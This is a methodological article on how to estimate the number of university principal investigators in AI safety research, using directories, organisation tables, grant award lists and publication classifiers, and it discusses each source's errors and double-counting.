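The list gives each person's institution but not their job title, which makes the affiliations easy to misread. Peter Clark is listed under the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit laboratory. David McAllester is listed under the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, which sounds like a company laboratory but awards doctorates in computer science. Sheila McIlraith is listed under the Vector Institute, a research institute in Toronto, but is also a professor at the University of Toronto. Deleting every entry that doesn't mention a university would correctly remove Clark, but it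 would also remove McAllester and McIlraith, who should be counted.

Compilers of such lists can include people who would never apply to join one. Bengio and Bau are both on this one, and 39 of its 58 people are not in the Future of Life Institute's faculty section. But the compiler has to guess at their interests. A professor of natural language processing whose papers on factual errors seemed relevant to "truthful and honest AI" may not think of herself as a safety researcher or want to supervise one.

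Compilers may also deliberately leave out people they know of. Linsefors's *Lots of Links*, a long directory of AI safety resources last updated in December 2024, lists organisations but has a policy of not naming individuals publicly. Linsefors notes that many interested academics are missing and invites readers who want more names to get in touch. Emailing a compiler may therefore turn up more professors than further searching.

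### Counting through organisations

McAleese's estimates start from organisations. The 2022 estimate lists every group known to do technical safety research, with an estimate and lower and upper bounds for its number of full-time researchers, and adds up the results. The best evidence of a group's size was a web page naming its researchers, followed by answers from people who worked there, a count of authors on its publications and posts, and LinkedIn's staff figures. To find people outside these groups, McAleese looked up everyone who had posted on the Alignment Forum in about six months. This produced the row of 80 "Other" researchers, which includes some academics. An earlier version used a rougher figure for the forum, until a commenter pointed out that several of the forum's most prominent authors were already counted under their employers.

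For the 2025 update, McAleese found organisations using Google searches and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, then visited their websites and estimated staff numbers by hand. The update gives 604 FTEs at active technical organisations and 500 at non-technical ones, for a total of about 1,100.

Staff estimates of this sort are shaky, but that matters less for PIs than for researchers. In 2022 McAleese put Bowman's group at 8 people, with a range of 2 to 10. At either end of the range, the group had one PI. What matters is whether a group has a row at all, and the 2025 table has 13 active rows for groups that belong to a single professor:

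| Professor | University | FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| David Krueger | Cambridge (as listed) | 15 |
| David Bau | Northeastern | 12 |
| Dylan Hadfield-Menell | MIT | 10 |
| Sharon Li | Wisconsin–Madison | 10 |
| Yaodong Yang | Peking University | 10 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | UC Berkeley | 9 |
| Vincent Conitzer | Carnegie Mellon | 8 |
| Max Tegmark | MIT | 5 |
| Dawn Song | UC Berkeley | 5 |
| Scott Niekum | UMass Amherst | 4 |
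| He He | New York University | 4 |
| Shi Feng | George Washington | 3 |
| Roman Yampolskiy | Louisville | 1 |
| **Total** | | **96** |

These groups make up 16% of the 604 technical FTEs and average a little over seven people each. A few other rows could arguably be included. The Alignment of Complex Systems group in Prague has 5 FTEs and ties to Charles University. Harvard's AI Safety Student Team also has 5, but it is a student organisation with no PI. Bengio has no row as a professor, but LawZero, the nonprofit he launched in 2025, is listed with 10 FTEs.

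The non-technical table can't be used to count PIs because none of its rows is for an individual professor. It includes universities only through large centres, such as Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology and two at Cambridge. One commenter pointed to a "gigantic literature" in the social sciences on AI governance and on policies to prevent existential risks, but the names of the professors who write it have to be found in other sources. The Future of Life Institute's list has a few, including Federico Faroldi, professor of ethics, law and AI at Pavia, and Michele Neitz at the University of San Francisco's law school.

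Hand-made tables are prone to mistakes. An early version of the 2025 table listed Apart Research, a nonprofit that runs research hackathons, twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. A reader noticed, and the current version has a single row of 30. The active total has gone from 620 to 604, but some other figures weren't corrected. The rows now add up to 629, including closed organisations, while the total printed under them is still 645, and the text refers to 70 organisations where the table has 69. These errors don't change the broad picture, but anyone counting from the table should add up the rows again before quoting a total.

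A harder problem is how much of an organisation to count. In 2022 McAleese first counted 10 non-technical researchers at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, then cut the figure to 4 after a commenter objected. The 2025 table lists 25 for the centre. A researcher at the centre replied that it also covers ethics and the humanities, and that perhaps a quarter of its work bears on the governance of very powerful AI, which would make the figure about 6. McAleese offered to lower the figure, but the table still lists 25.

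### Professors who don't use the label

The main objection to McAleese's 2025 estimate was that it relied on safety-branded organisations. A commenter at CHAI, who works on technical safety in academia, argued that this approach substantially underestimated the number of people working on AI safety. Some employees of safety organisations don't work on safety, which inflates the total, but the commenter expected the omissions to outweigh them.

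McAleese agreed, giving the example of someone who thinks of herself as a language-model researcher and splits her time between testing models on benchmarks and developing alignment methods. The estimate would leave her out. The commenter added that it would also miss some people who work more or less completely on safety but don't describe themselves that way or belong to a safety organisation, and suggested looking at Chinese research institutes and at "Responsible AI" programmes in American universities. McAleese considered adding an "other" category for researchers like these, but the table doesn't have one.

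The commenter was right, and branding isn't the only problem. Only nine of the 64 faculty in the Future of Life Institute's community lead a group with an active row in the 2025 table. The others publicly accept the label "existential safety", yet most of them are missing from the table, probably because an ordinary university group doesn't look like an organisation. It may have no founding date and no name beyond the professor's, and its website may list papers on several subjects. Someone searching for AI safety organisations will find it only if the professor is already well known for safety work.

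### Affiliated faculty at university centres

Besides the 13 professors' groups, the 2025 table lists two active university centres on the technical side, CHAI with 10 FTEs and the Stanford Center for AI Safety with 20. They raise the academic share from 96 FTEs to 126, or 21% of the total. The number of PIs they add is much less certain. If the centres had as many people per PI as the 13 groups, their 30 FTEs would imply about four PIs, but the centres list far more on their own web pages.

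| Centre | Faculty or faculty directors | Affiliates with a professor's title | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI | 10 | 24 | 34 |
| Stanford Center for AI Safety | 3 | 18 | 21 |
| Both | 13 | 42 | 55 |

Adding only the core faculty to the 13 professors gives 26 PIs. Adding the affiliates as well gives 65, after removing Krueger, Song and Steinhardt, who are CHAI affiliates and already have their own rows. Including affiliates therefore makes the total from the same list of organisations two and a half times as large.

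Many affiliates work on subjects other than AI safety. The Stanford Center for AI Safety includes a professor of infectious diseases, a clinical assistant professor of psychiatry and two emeriti, one from the University of Michigan. CHAI's affiliates include professors of sociology, economics, business, and gender and women's studies. Such people can be useful to a centre as advisers or occasional co-authors without leading research on AI safety or being willing to take a student who wants to do it.

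The core faculty need checking too. At least four of CHAI's ten work at other universities, so a count by institution would misplace them. CHAI's page says Emma Pierson develops data science and machine learning methods to study inequality and healthcare, which might count under a broad definition but hardly under a narrow one. The graduate students at Stanford's centre suggest what it means by safety. Of the 39 on its page, two describe their subject as AI alignment, while four work on navigation for the Moon. Much of the rest of the work is on verifying or testing robots, aircraft and other autonomous systems, which is safety research in the older engineering sense. A narrow count would exclude most of it. 80,000 Hours suggests three supervisors at Stanford, none of whom is among the centre's 21 faculty.

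Dropping all affiliates would be a mistake, because CHAI's include Krueger and Steinhardt, who lead two of the best-known university alignment groups. A better method is to read what students have written about themselves and note their supervisors. Mark Bedaywi, a CHAI doctoral student who works on AI safety and economics, is advised by Stuart Russell and by Nika Haghtalab, who is only an affiliate but evidently supervises relevant work. Niklas Lauffer, another student interested in AI safety, is advised by Russell and Sanjit Seshia, and CHAI's page doesn't list Seshia as faculty or as an affiliate. One such student isn't enough to meet the rule of a quarter of the group's work or two doctoral students, but is a good reason to look at the rest of the group.

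Centre pages also go out of date. CHAI's biography of the psychologist Tania Lombrozo still describes her July 2018 move to Princeton as upcoming. Even people inside a centre find its page hard to interpret. The CHAI commenter called McAleese's figure of 10 FTEs a major undercount and estimated 18, but warned that not everyone on the website works on AI safety. In a 2022 post, McAleese had estimated 25 for the centre, with a range of 5 to 50. A commenter on that post said that many people on the website did no safety research, but that definitely more than five did.

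### Signatures on a statement

A professor's signature on the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* (2023) does not show that they work on AI safety, because signing took little time and committed nobody to any research. Hundreds of people signed, many of them professors. The one-sentence statement calls for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority on the scale of pandemics and nuclear war. Its stated aims were to make it easier to voice such concerns and to show how many experts and public figures shared them.

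The signatories include the musician Grimes, a US congressman, a former president of Estonia, and professors of physics, law, religion and molecular biology. The Center for AI Safety marks some of them as "AI Scientists", but that group still includes people who don't belong in the count. Many are computer science professors who may have been worried about AI in 2023 without changing what their group studied, and a few had already retired.

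Signing the statement and appearing on another list isn't much better evidence that a professor works on AI safety. Stephen Luby signed the statement and is an affiliate of the Stanford centre, but holds a chair in infectious diseases. Juliana Schroeder, a signatory and CHAI affiliate, is a business-school professor who studies how people infer what others are thinking. A missing signature doesn't show a lack of interest either, since a professor can work every day on making language models safer and still think the comparison with nuclear war is overblown. The signatures are best used as a list of people whose publications might be worth checking.

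## Counting from grant lists

A grant is stronger evidence of safety research than a signature or a profile tag, because the investigator wrote a proposal, reviewers judged it relevant, and the money funds specific work. Many award lists also name the person in charge of each project, which is most of the information needed to count principal investigators. But each funder chooses what to support, so the total depends on which funders are included.

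The steps are:

1. Choose the funding programmes and save each one's statement of scope, which determines whether its awards belong in a narrow count or only in a broad one.
2. Write down every named investigator, with their institution and role.
3. Drop companies and nonprofits, after checking whether a professor is a partner on the project.
4. Match people across awards by full name and research subject.
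5. Date each award and note how long it runs.
6. Decide whether co-investigators count.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, companies and charities. Its scope suits a narrow count because, according to the institute's *Our priority research areas*, projects had to address one of two questions: how to prevent AI systems from carrying out actions that endanger collective security even when they attempt them, or how to design systems that don't attempt them.

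In *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the UK AI Security Institute reported more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. It shortlisted 101 and funded 60 in February 2026, so at most 7.5% of applications succeeded. The funded projects came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*.

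Both announcements promised a second round in the summer of 2026, but the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely. The institute expects to offer other academic grants. So far, a count can use only the first round.

The February announcement links to a full list of awardees, and a complete count should start there. Other public announcements identify ten of the 60 projects, counting four Canadian awards that are probably among them. CIFAR, a Canadian research institute that helps fund the Alignment Project, described those four in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026).

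| Subject | Named investigators | Institution |
|---|---|---|
| "Scientist AI", a system designed to be safe | None | LawZero (nonprofit) |
| Rules and incentives for AI systems | Dirk Bergemann, Stephen Morris | Yale, MIT |
| More predictable training | Eva Silverstein, Surya Ganguli | Stanford |
| A mathematical model of misalignment | Ben Van Roy | Stanford |
| Data that reflect honest human preferences | John Duchi, Ben Van Roy, Ramesh Johari | Stanford |
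| Models that notice when someone is testing them | Sahar Abdelnabi, Maksym Andriushchenko, Jonas Geiping | ELLIS Institute Tübingen |
| Guarantees for groups of AI agents | Zhijing Jin | Toronto |
| Corrective training of models that resist it | Linglong Kong | Alberta |
| Simulated physics data for studying how AI learns | Yonatan Kahn | Toronto |
| Estimating very rare failures | Bei Jiang | Alberta |

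Eight of the ten known projects have university leads, so the total for the whole round of 60 is between eight and 58. The ten aren't a random sample. The funder picked three to illustrate the range of its portfolio, and the others are known because a university, an institute or CIFAR publicised them. If the sample were random, the usual 95% interval would run from about 44% to 97%, or 27 to 58 projects. Applying the 80% share to all 60 would give 48 university-led projects, but this is only a reasonable guess. The number of different people leading the projects, and how many of them had worked on alignment before, can't be worked out from the totals.

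### Projects are not people

The Tübingen award shows why counting projects is no substitute for counting PIs. Abdelnabi, Andriushchenko and Geiping share the grant, but each leads a separate research group. The ELLIS Institute (2026) says the grant will pay for five researchers to work full time for two years on test awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested.

This project therefore adds three PIs under the functional rule but none under the strict rule, because the three are independent group leaders rather than tenure-track professors. A count of funded researchers would add five. Each count correctly answers a different question, but a spreadsheet with a single "awards" column would record only the one award.

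Stanford's three identified projects list six investigators, but these are only five people because Van Roy is on two of the projects. *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees*, a notice from Stanford's management science and engineering department, mentions Van Roy and Johari before Duchi on their joint project, although Duchi leads it, so taking the first name as the lead would have been wrong here.

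Whether to count co-investigators depends on the purpose. Someone looking for possible supervisors should include those who run their own groups, since any of them might take a student on the project. But a co-investigator may contribute only one afternoon a month, which would be unlikely to meet a minimum share of their research time. It is best to record leads and co-investigators in separate columns and report both totals.

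### What other programmes add

The share of projects with university leads is high in most of the programmes whose award lists are easy to find.

| Programme | Scope | Awards | University-led, of those with a known lead institution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, 2026 | Risks from misaligned AI | 60 | 8 of 10 |
| Open Philanthropy alignment awards | Understanding and aligning deep learning systems | 23 named recipients | 22 of 23 |
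| Schmidt Sciences, first round, 2025 | Testing the safety of language models | 27 | 23 of 25 |
| NSF Safe Learning-Enabled Systems, first round, 2023 | Safety of systems that learn, including robots and vehicles | 11 | 11 of 11 |
| CIFAR Catalyst, first cohort, 2025 | Misinformation, robustness, privacy, alignment and other topics | 10 | 10 of 10 |
| CIFAR Catalyst, second cohort, 2026 | Social science and humanities research on AI safety | 8 | 8 of 8 |

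Of the 87 projects or recipients in the table with a known lead institution, 82 are at universities, so dropping companies and nonprofits changes little. It would matter more for the AI Safety Fund. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists a cohort of 11 that includes the California Institute of Technology and Apollo Research, which is building monitors for scheming AI agents.

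The easiest list to use comes from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving. It names 23 recipients of awards totalling $15.7 million and gives one institution for each. All are at universities except Peter Clark, who is at the Allen Institute for AI. The list may be incomplete, because the funder introduces the names with "include". The funder gives no award date and says only that it updated the amount in March 2024. Four of the list's subject headings are identical to headings in 80,000 Hours' list of supervisors, and both lists contain Clark and David McAllester, a less obvious choice. One list was probably a source for the other, so the two compilers did not necessarily choose the professors on both lists independently.

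The US National Science Foundation's announcement of 11 awards worth $10.9 million described each project and named the universities, but not the investigators. It listed universities 18 times across the projects, covering 15 different institutions. Finding the investigators means searching each university's news pages. *GRASP Faculty Members Awarded Two Inaugural NSF SLES Grants* (Mallon, 2023) names Nikolai Matni and George Pappas of the University of Pennsylvania on one project and Dinesh Jayaraman, also at Penn, on another. These three, plus at least one investigator at each of the other 14 institutions, make at least 17 people.

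Few of them would belong in a narrow count. Two of the 11 projects are plainly about generative AI, one at Harvard and one shared by UCLA and Illinois. Others deal with power grids, self-driving cars or mathematical guarantees for robots. The 11 are only part of the programme, since NSF's *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* (2023) had a second deadline in January 2024. Open Philanthropy gave NSF $5 million to pass on through this programme, so anyone adding up safety funding from both organisations would count that money twice.

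Schmidt Sciences, a nonprofit set up by Eric and Wendy Schmidt, announced 27 projects in *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025). The programme's main page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, now lists the titles of those projects and of 20 more on inference-time compute (the computing a model does while answering), but it doesn't name the investigators, which makes them hard to count. A copy of an earlier version of the page on Granted AI, a grant-search website, gives 37 names for 25 of the first 27 projects. Four of the 37 work at nonprofits, including Evan Miyazono of Atlas Computing, who previously led research at a company, according to Schmidt Sciences' *Evan Miyazono*.

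Schmidt Sciences' own directory, *Awardees*, could fill some of the gaps, but it mixes safety researchers with astronomers, biologists and others. It lists Andriushchenko under "Science of Trustworthy AI", while Miyazono's page uses the programme's older name, "AI Safety Science", so a search for either label alone could miss people. Project titles can also change. The Tech Policy Lab's *Co-Director receives Schmidt Sciences award* (2026) reports a $300,000 grant to Aylin Caliskan for "Towards Understanding Motivated Reasoning in LLMs". The closest title on the funder's page is "Large Language Model Safety in Inference-Time Motivated Reasoning", which is probably the same project.

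Canada's programme is the broadest of these. The federal government created the Canadian AI Safety Institute and pays CIFAR to run its research programme. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reported that it would start with current and emerging risks rather than existential ones. Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*, named 16 researchers, all academics, on the first ten Catalyst projects. The projects range from getting AI agents to debate human norms, which fits a narrow definition, to a "black box" recorder for automated chemistry laboratories.

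The second cohort is further from a typical list of alignment researchers. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) names 24 people on eight projects. Five are listed without a university, including a partner from the Secwepemc Nation and employees of two technology companies. The project topics include Indigenous governance of AI, chatbots' influence on voters, and artificial empathy in medicine. *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026) reported 12 CIFAR projects for 2025, and CIFAR raised its count to 16 in February 2026 by adding the four alignment awards. The eight new projects would bring the total to 24 projects, but four of these are also among the Alignment Project's 60, so adding the two totals would count them twice.

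### Matching the names

Five of these sources give enough names to combine: Open Philanthropy's list, the first Schmidt round, the ten identified Alignment Project awards and the two Catalyst cohorts. Together they have 104 entries for 96 people who, as far as the lists show, have a university post or a research group of their own. Jin appears on three lists. Yoshua Bengio, Ganguli, Geiping, Tatsunori Hashimoto, Daniel Kang and David Krueger each appear on two.

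A program would get some of these matches wrong. Open Philanthropy spells Hashimoto's name "Hashimo", and the Schmidt list shortens Tatsunori to "Tatsu". Matching on surnames alone would merge Bo Li with Sharon Li, and Matthew Taylor of Alberta with Jacob Taylor of First Nations University. Institutions are a poor check because people move or hold several posts. Gillian Hadfield's entry for the first Catalyst cohort lists the Vector Institute, Johns Hopkins and Toronto, with Toronto marked "on leave".

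Counting only the stated or first-named lead of each project reduces the 96 to about 67, so including co-investigators raises the total by 43%. Leaving out the two Catalyst cohorts, which have the broadest scope, reduces the 96 to 63. Job titles still need checking, because most of the lists give a person's institution but not their job. Adams (2025), in *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, confirms two of the titles.

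Only seven of the 96 people appear on more than one list. This could mean that there are many more researchers for other funders to find, or that these funders have different priorities. The lists are also not independent. Schmidt Sciences helps fund the Alignment Project, and two Schmidt Sciences grantees, Bengio and Zico Kolter, are on the Alignment Project's advisory board.

### How grants distort the count

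A count based on grant lists uses whatever definition the funder set in its call for proposals. The second Catalyst cohort has so many social scientists because CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) invited only projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities. A technical researcher missing from the cohort may not have been eligible to lead a project. The UK AI Security Institute's *Grants* also lists 20 projects from a programme with a wider scope, on "systemic" safety. One of these, at the University of Leeds, explores how AI agents cooperate in telecoms, according to the institute. Adding a broader programme like this to a narrow count would make the field appear to grow when only the definition had changed.

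Grants also attract people who are new to the subject, often because the funder wants them to. In *The Alignment Project*, its call for applicants, the UK AI Security Institute welcomed people "just beginning to explore" these research areas and said that solving the problem would require researchers who might never have considered it. Bergemann and Morris, for example, are economists who apply the theory of incentives to alignment. The stated purpose of their project is alignment research, but the award doesn't show how much time they will spend on it.

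The size of a grant can suggest how much of an investigator's group works on safety. Each award in the first Catalyst cohort provides $100,000 for one year and supports up to two postdocs. Two postdocs would be a third of a group of six, but a tenth of a group of 20. Awards above $1 million from Schmidt Sciences' 2026 call would be better evidence, because at that size Schmidt Sciences gives priority to projects that are demonstrably a primary focus of the lead investigators.

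Established PIs can be missing from grant lists because they have other funding or never needed a grant with "safety" in the title. Of the 13 professors whose groups have their own rows in McAleese's 2025 table, only six appear among the 96: Krueger, David Bau, Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Sharon Li, Dawn Song and He He. The other seven, including Jacob Steinhardt, Max Tegmark and Yaodong Yang, lead groups totalling 40 full-time equivalents. Some may be among the 50 Alignment Project awards not identified above, or have grants from the same funders outside these rounds. Still, the gap is large for such well-known people, and it fits the finding that only 150 of 954 conference safety papers in 2026 had backing from a tracked safety organisation or funder.

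Some grants are hard to find because they pass through another organisation. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, received $12 million from Open Philanthropy to give to academics and independent researchers. A count based on Open Philanthropy's grants would miss those academics if it excluded FAR.AI as a nonprofit. *Grantmaking* explains that FAR.AI considers only people nominated by experts with a strong track record, so a researcher whom no established expert knows is unlikely to appear among its grantees.

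An award also doesn't show that the work continues. Samuel Bowman is on Open Philanthropy's list, but Bowman's university group no longer exists. The first Catalyst awards, announced in June 2025, were for one year and should have ended by late 2026 unless CIFAR extends them. For a count dated December 2026, the ELLIS grant is evidence of current work, but a first-cohort Catalyst award is a reason to look for a recent paper or a student still on the project.

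### What the applications suggest about supply

The Alignment Project rejected more applicants than there are people on all the lists above. More than 740 applications failed, and an award list doesn't name the people who submitted them. At least 34 countries had applicants but no winning project. The 41 shortlisted proposals that failed are the most interesting, because they had already passed an assessment of relevance, feasibility and the team's ability. If the institute asked those applicants for permission to share their names, a count could include people whom no other source would find.

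However, the number of applications can differ from the number of PIs who applied. Schmidt Sciences' *The Science of Trustworthy AI Research Agenda* (2026) allows a PI to submit several applications to its programme, and one application can have several PIs (the Tübingen one had three). Some people also apply to more than one programme, so adding up applicants across programmes would count them repeatedly. For example, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* includes a question about reusing failed applications from two of the institute's earlier programmes.

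If each of the 466 institutions put forward at least one lead applicant of its own, there were at least roughly 466 lead applicants, but the institutions may not all be universities. If universities sent between half and nine-tenths of 800 applications, and each lead applicant sent 1.2 on average, there would be 333 to 600 academic leads. Both assumptions are invented, and the institute could replace them with figures from its records.

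Even so, several hundred academics were probably willing to lead an alignment project if someone paid for it. This helps a funder judge whether there are enough people to support, but applying is weak evidence of ability or commitment. With up to £1 million available, some applicants will have redescribed work they already did, and the institute didn't publish how many proposals it rejected as irrelevant rather than weaker than the winners. A better test would be to ask a sample of the unsuccessful applicants a year later whether they had started the research anyway.

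## Counting from publication records

Directories and grant lists include only professors whom a compiler or funder has noticed. Almost every professor publishes, though, so a search of papers can find people who have never joined a safety community or applied for a safety grant. The person counting has to pick the safety papers out of all AI research, then work out which of their authors lead research groups.

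### What the Emerging Technology Observatory counts

The largest set of safety papers comes from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that publishes data on research trends. No journal or subject category covers all of AI safety, so ETO wrote its own definition. A paper qualifies if it focuses on getting AI systems to do their intended job in real-world use with minimal harmful side effects.

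AI safety research normally includes work on robustness, explainability, unwanted bias, alignment with human values, monitoring and control, and field testing. It also includes less obvious subjects, such as user training and AI systems that coordinate with people or each other. It normally excludes most work on privacy, surveys of AI researchers, research agendas, and the use of AI against problems that exist independently of AI, such as crime. Policy research is less likely to qualify, even if it discusses safety, because it usually tries to change developers' incentives rather than the systems themselves.

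ETO calls its definition broad by design, but it leaves out some work that the narrow definition includes. ETO excludes a paper on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise governments, because it counts only a system's direct effects. It probably also excludes a paper arguing that developers should prefer one ethical theory to another, but probably includes a method for making a system follow that theory. A governance professor, or a theorist whose papers mostly reframe the problem, could work full-time on catastrophic risk without appearing in the data. Removing the fairness and self-driving-car papers from ETO's set would therefore not produce a complete narrow count.

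### How the classifier works and how often it is wrong

ETO's underlying collection has more than 280 million articles, so ETO trained a classifier, a program that sorts papers into categories. To train it, according to ETO's *Documentation* for the collection, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 papers and marked each one as safety or not safety. Other researchers independently marked 256 of the same papers using the same written definition, and their judgements matched the staff's 75% of the time.

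The team then wrote 83 rough rules for recognising safety papers, most of them based on keywords, venues or years of publication. It applied these rules to the marked papers and to 15,000 unmarked AI papers, and trained a statistical model on the resulting labels. It used the model to classify all the English-language AI articles in the collection.

In a test on held-back papers, 73.1% of the papers the classifier flagged were about safety (its precision), and it flagged 79.8% of all the safety papers (its recall).

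ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, some 2% of all AI research. If the test scores hold for the whole set, about 32,900 of these are safety papers, 12,100 are not, and another 8,300 safety papers are missing. The corrected total is about 41,200, only 8% below the published one, because the missed papers offset most of the false positives. Errors in a list of names don't cancel this way, since wrongly including a robotics professor doesn't make up for leaving out an alignment professor.

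The real precision could well be lower than 73%. ETO's scores imply that about 31% of the test papers were about safety, probably because ETO drew part of its sample from safety-related conferences and workshops. In AI research as a whole the share is a few percent, so for each safety paper there are many more unrelated papers that the classifier could flag by mistake. The published scores don't show how many it does flag. Reading 200 randomly chosen flagged papers would measure the precision to within about six percentage points, and should probably be done before using the data to count people.

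### Newer totals, and a warning about comparing them

ETO's figures now cover 2019 to 2024. Its *AI safety* page reports that authors at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles in those years, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles worldwide. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* reports nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, roughly 10% of AI research. All AI research would then be close to 2 million articles, and safety about 2.8% of it.

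These figures don't fit well with the older ones. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* gave about 30,000 articles for 2017 to 2022, 40% of them with American authors, or about 12,000. The next release gave 45,000 articles, 30% of them with American authors, or about 13,500. The latest has 11,829 with American authors, although it covers a later six-year period, when researchers were publishing more on safety. The number is unlikely to have really fallen, and most of the change is probably due to ETO updating its data sources and its method of identifying authors' organisations in August 2025. Comparisons over time should use a single release.

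The page also ranks universities, with Carnegie Mellon first at 646 articles and Tsinghua second at 588. Georgia Tech has 358 and the Technical University of Munich 340, but McAleese's 2025 table of safety organisations lists no professor's group at either. Some of this difference comes from ETO's wide definition, but the gap is still a good reason to search both universities for principal investigators.

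A reader can repeat the paper count with public data. ETO's *Documentation* for its Emerging Technology Overlay describes a file, updated monthly, that covers every paper in OpenAlex, a free database of academic publications. One column shows whether ETO's classifier labeled the paper as being about AI safety. A reader can keep the papers marked "true" and look up their authors in OpenAlex to get a first list of names.

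This list will be least complete for China and for the past two years. ETO has lost access to much of the Chinese-language literature, and the classifier runs only on papers with an English title or abstract. New papers also take time to reach the databases, and ETO warns that the most recent two years may be materially incomplete. A count made in December 2026 would therefore miss some of the newest professors, who are the most likely to have room for students.

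### Every paper at three conferences

A tracker published in 2026 covers far fewer papers and is closer to a narrow definition. Its makers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the three leading machine-learning conferences. The model put each paper into one of four categories:

- AI safety, meaning the safety of frontier systems and misalignment
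- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

It classified 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as being about AI safety. It then assigned each paper one of 17 topics and scored how central safety was to it.

| Topic | Papers |
|---|---|
| Interpretability | 657 |
| Alignment training | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | 298 |
| Red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) | 286 |
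| Safeguards | 199 |
| Scalable oversight (supervising AI on work that people can't easily check) | 164 |
| Eleven smaller topics | 267 |
| Total | 2,328 |

For the years 2019 to 2024, which both sources cover, the tracker has 585 safety papers and ETO has about 56,000, nearly a hundred times as many. The obvious explanation is ETO's broader definition, but coverage matters more. ETO's classifier sorted some 2 million AI articles in those years, 63 times as many as the 31,566 that the three conferences accepted. The shares of papers judged to be about safety are much closer, at 2.8% and 1.9%. (If safety research is more common at these conferences than in AI research generally, which seems likely, the definitions differ by more than those two percentages suggest.)

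The tracker covers only three conferences, so it can't represent the whole field. It leaves out workshop papers, preprints (papers posted online before peer review), reports and blog posts, where a large part of safety research appears. It has only 26 papers on policy and governance and nine on control, which aims to keep an AI system from doing damage even if it is misaligned. Law professors and philosophers seldom submit to machine-learning conferences. The 2026 figures don't include NeurIPS. But 2,113 of the 2,328 papers date from 2024 or later, so their authors are mostly still active. The tracker also publishes the model's reasoning for each paper, so doubtful ones are easy to check.

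The tracker's makers also searched the first page and acknowledgements of each safety paper for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders, and used a language model to check whether each match was a real affiliation or credit. About 600 of roughly 2,300 papers had a confirmed match. The makers think they missed around 10% of affiliations, but even allowing for that, about seven papers in ten would have no link to the organisations and funders on the list. Open Philanthropy, by far the most frequently credited charitable funder, appeared on 120 papers, about 5%. Grant lists and tables of organisations are most likely to miss the professors who wrote papers without any such link.

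Preprints need another source. For *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020*, a newcomer to the field asked Claude, Anthropic's language model, to find safety papers and existing lists of them, and got about 350 papers. The newcomer then collected some 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and kept the ones Claude confidently classed as safety. The database now has close to 4,000 papers. The citation rule favours people who read the safety literature. It is a fairly good test of whether someone means to work on safety, but it misses a robustness professor who solves a similar problem and cites nobody in the field. *The Guardrail* uses a language model to sort new preprints every day, which can help keep a list up to date.

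### From names to people

The second conversion starts with names, and many people can share one name. Databases such as OpenAlex give each author an identifier, but their programs make two kinds of mistake. *A precision-driven evaluation protocol for author name disambiguation* (Cappelli, Colavizza and Peroni, 2026) calls these lumping, which merges different people's publications into one record, and splitting, which spreads one person's publications over several records.

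When one paper is enough to count, lumping two people's papers into one record makes a count of people too low, and splitting one person's papers across records makes it too high. A higher minimum can reverse both effects. If two people with one safety paper each are lumped together, they pass a two-paper minimum as one person, though neither should count. If a professor's three safety papers are split between two identifiers, she fails a three-paper minimum that she should pass.

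When a database merges several people into one author record, the worst cases are easy to see. *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026) found a "Xiaohong Chen" in OpenAlex with 19,030 publications, more than one a day for 50 years. These errors are especially common with Chinese names. They also make any rule based on the share of a professor's work that is about safety unreliable, since ten safety papers are a negligible part of 19,030.

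Smaller errors are common too. Porter (2026), in *What It Costs to Trust a Source*, compared OpenAlex and Dimensions with the publication records that 30 institutions keep for their own staff. The institutions' records confirmed 50.4% of the papers that OpenAlex attributed to the matched researchers and 69.6% of the papers that Dimensions attributed to them. Porter works for Digital Science, which owns Dimensions, and some of the unconfirmed papers may be correctly attributed but missing from the institution's record. Even with generous allowance for possible bias and missing records, OpenAlex identifiers are too unreliable to use for counting PIs without checking them.

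*Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a study of transport research, uses a cleaning routine that would also work here. The routine starts from the OpenAlex identifier and merges records that share an ORCID, a personal number that researchers register for themselves. Where there is no identifier, it matches records by surname and first initial. This produced several thousand merges. The routine also covered the case of one researcher, Lijun Sun, whose work OpenAlex had split five ways. A check of prolific authors with the same name then found 164 more possible splits. Automatic merging can't catch everything, because OpenAlex sometimes attaches the wrong ORCID to a person. For safety researchers, surname and initial should only suggest a match for someone to check, because "Y. Yang" or "B. Li" could be any of dozens of people.

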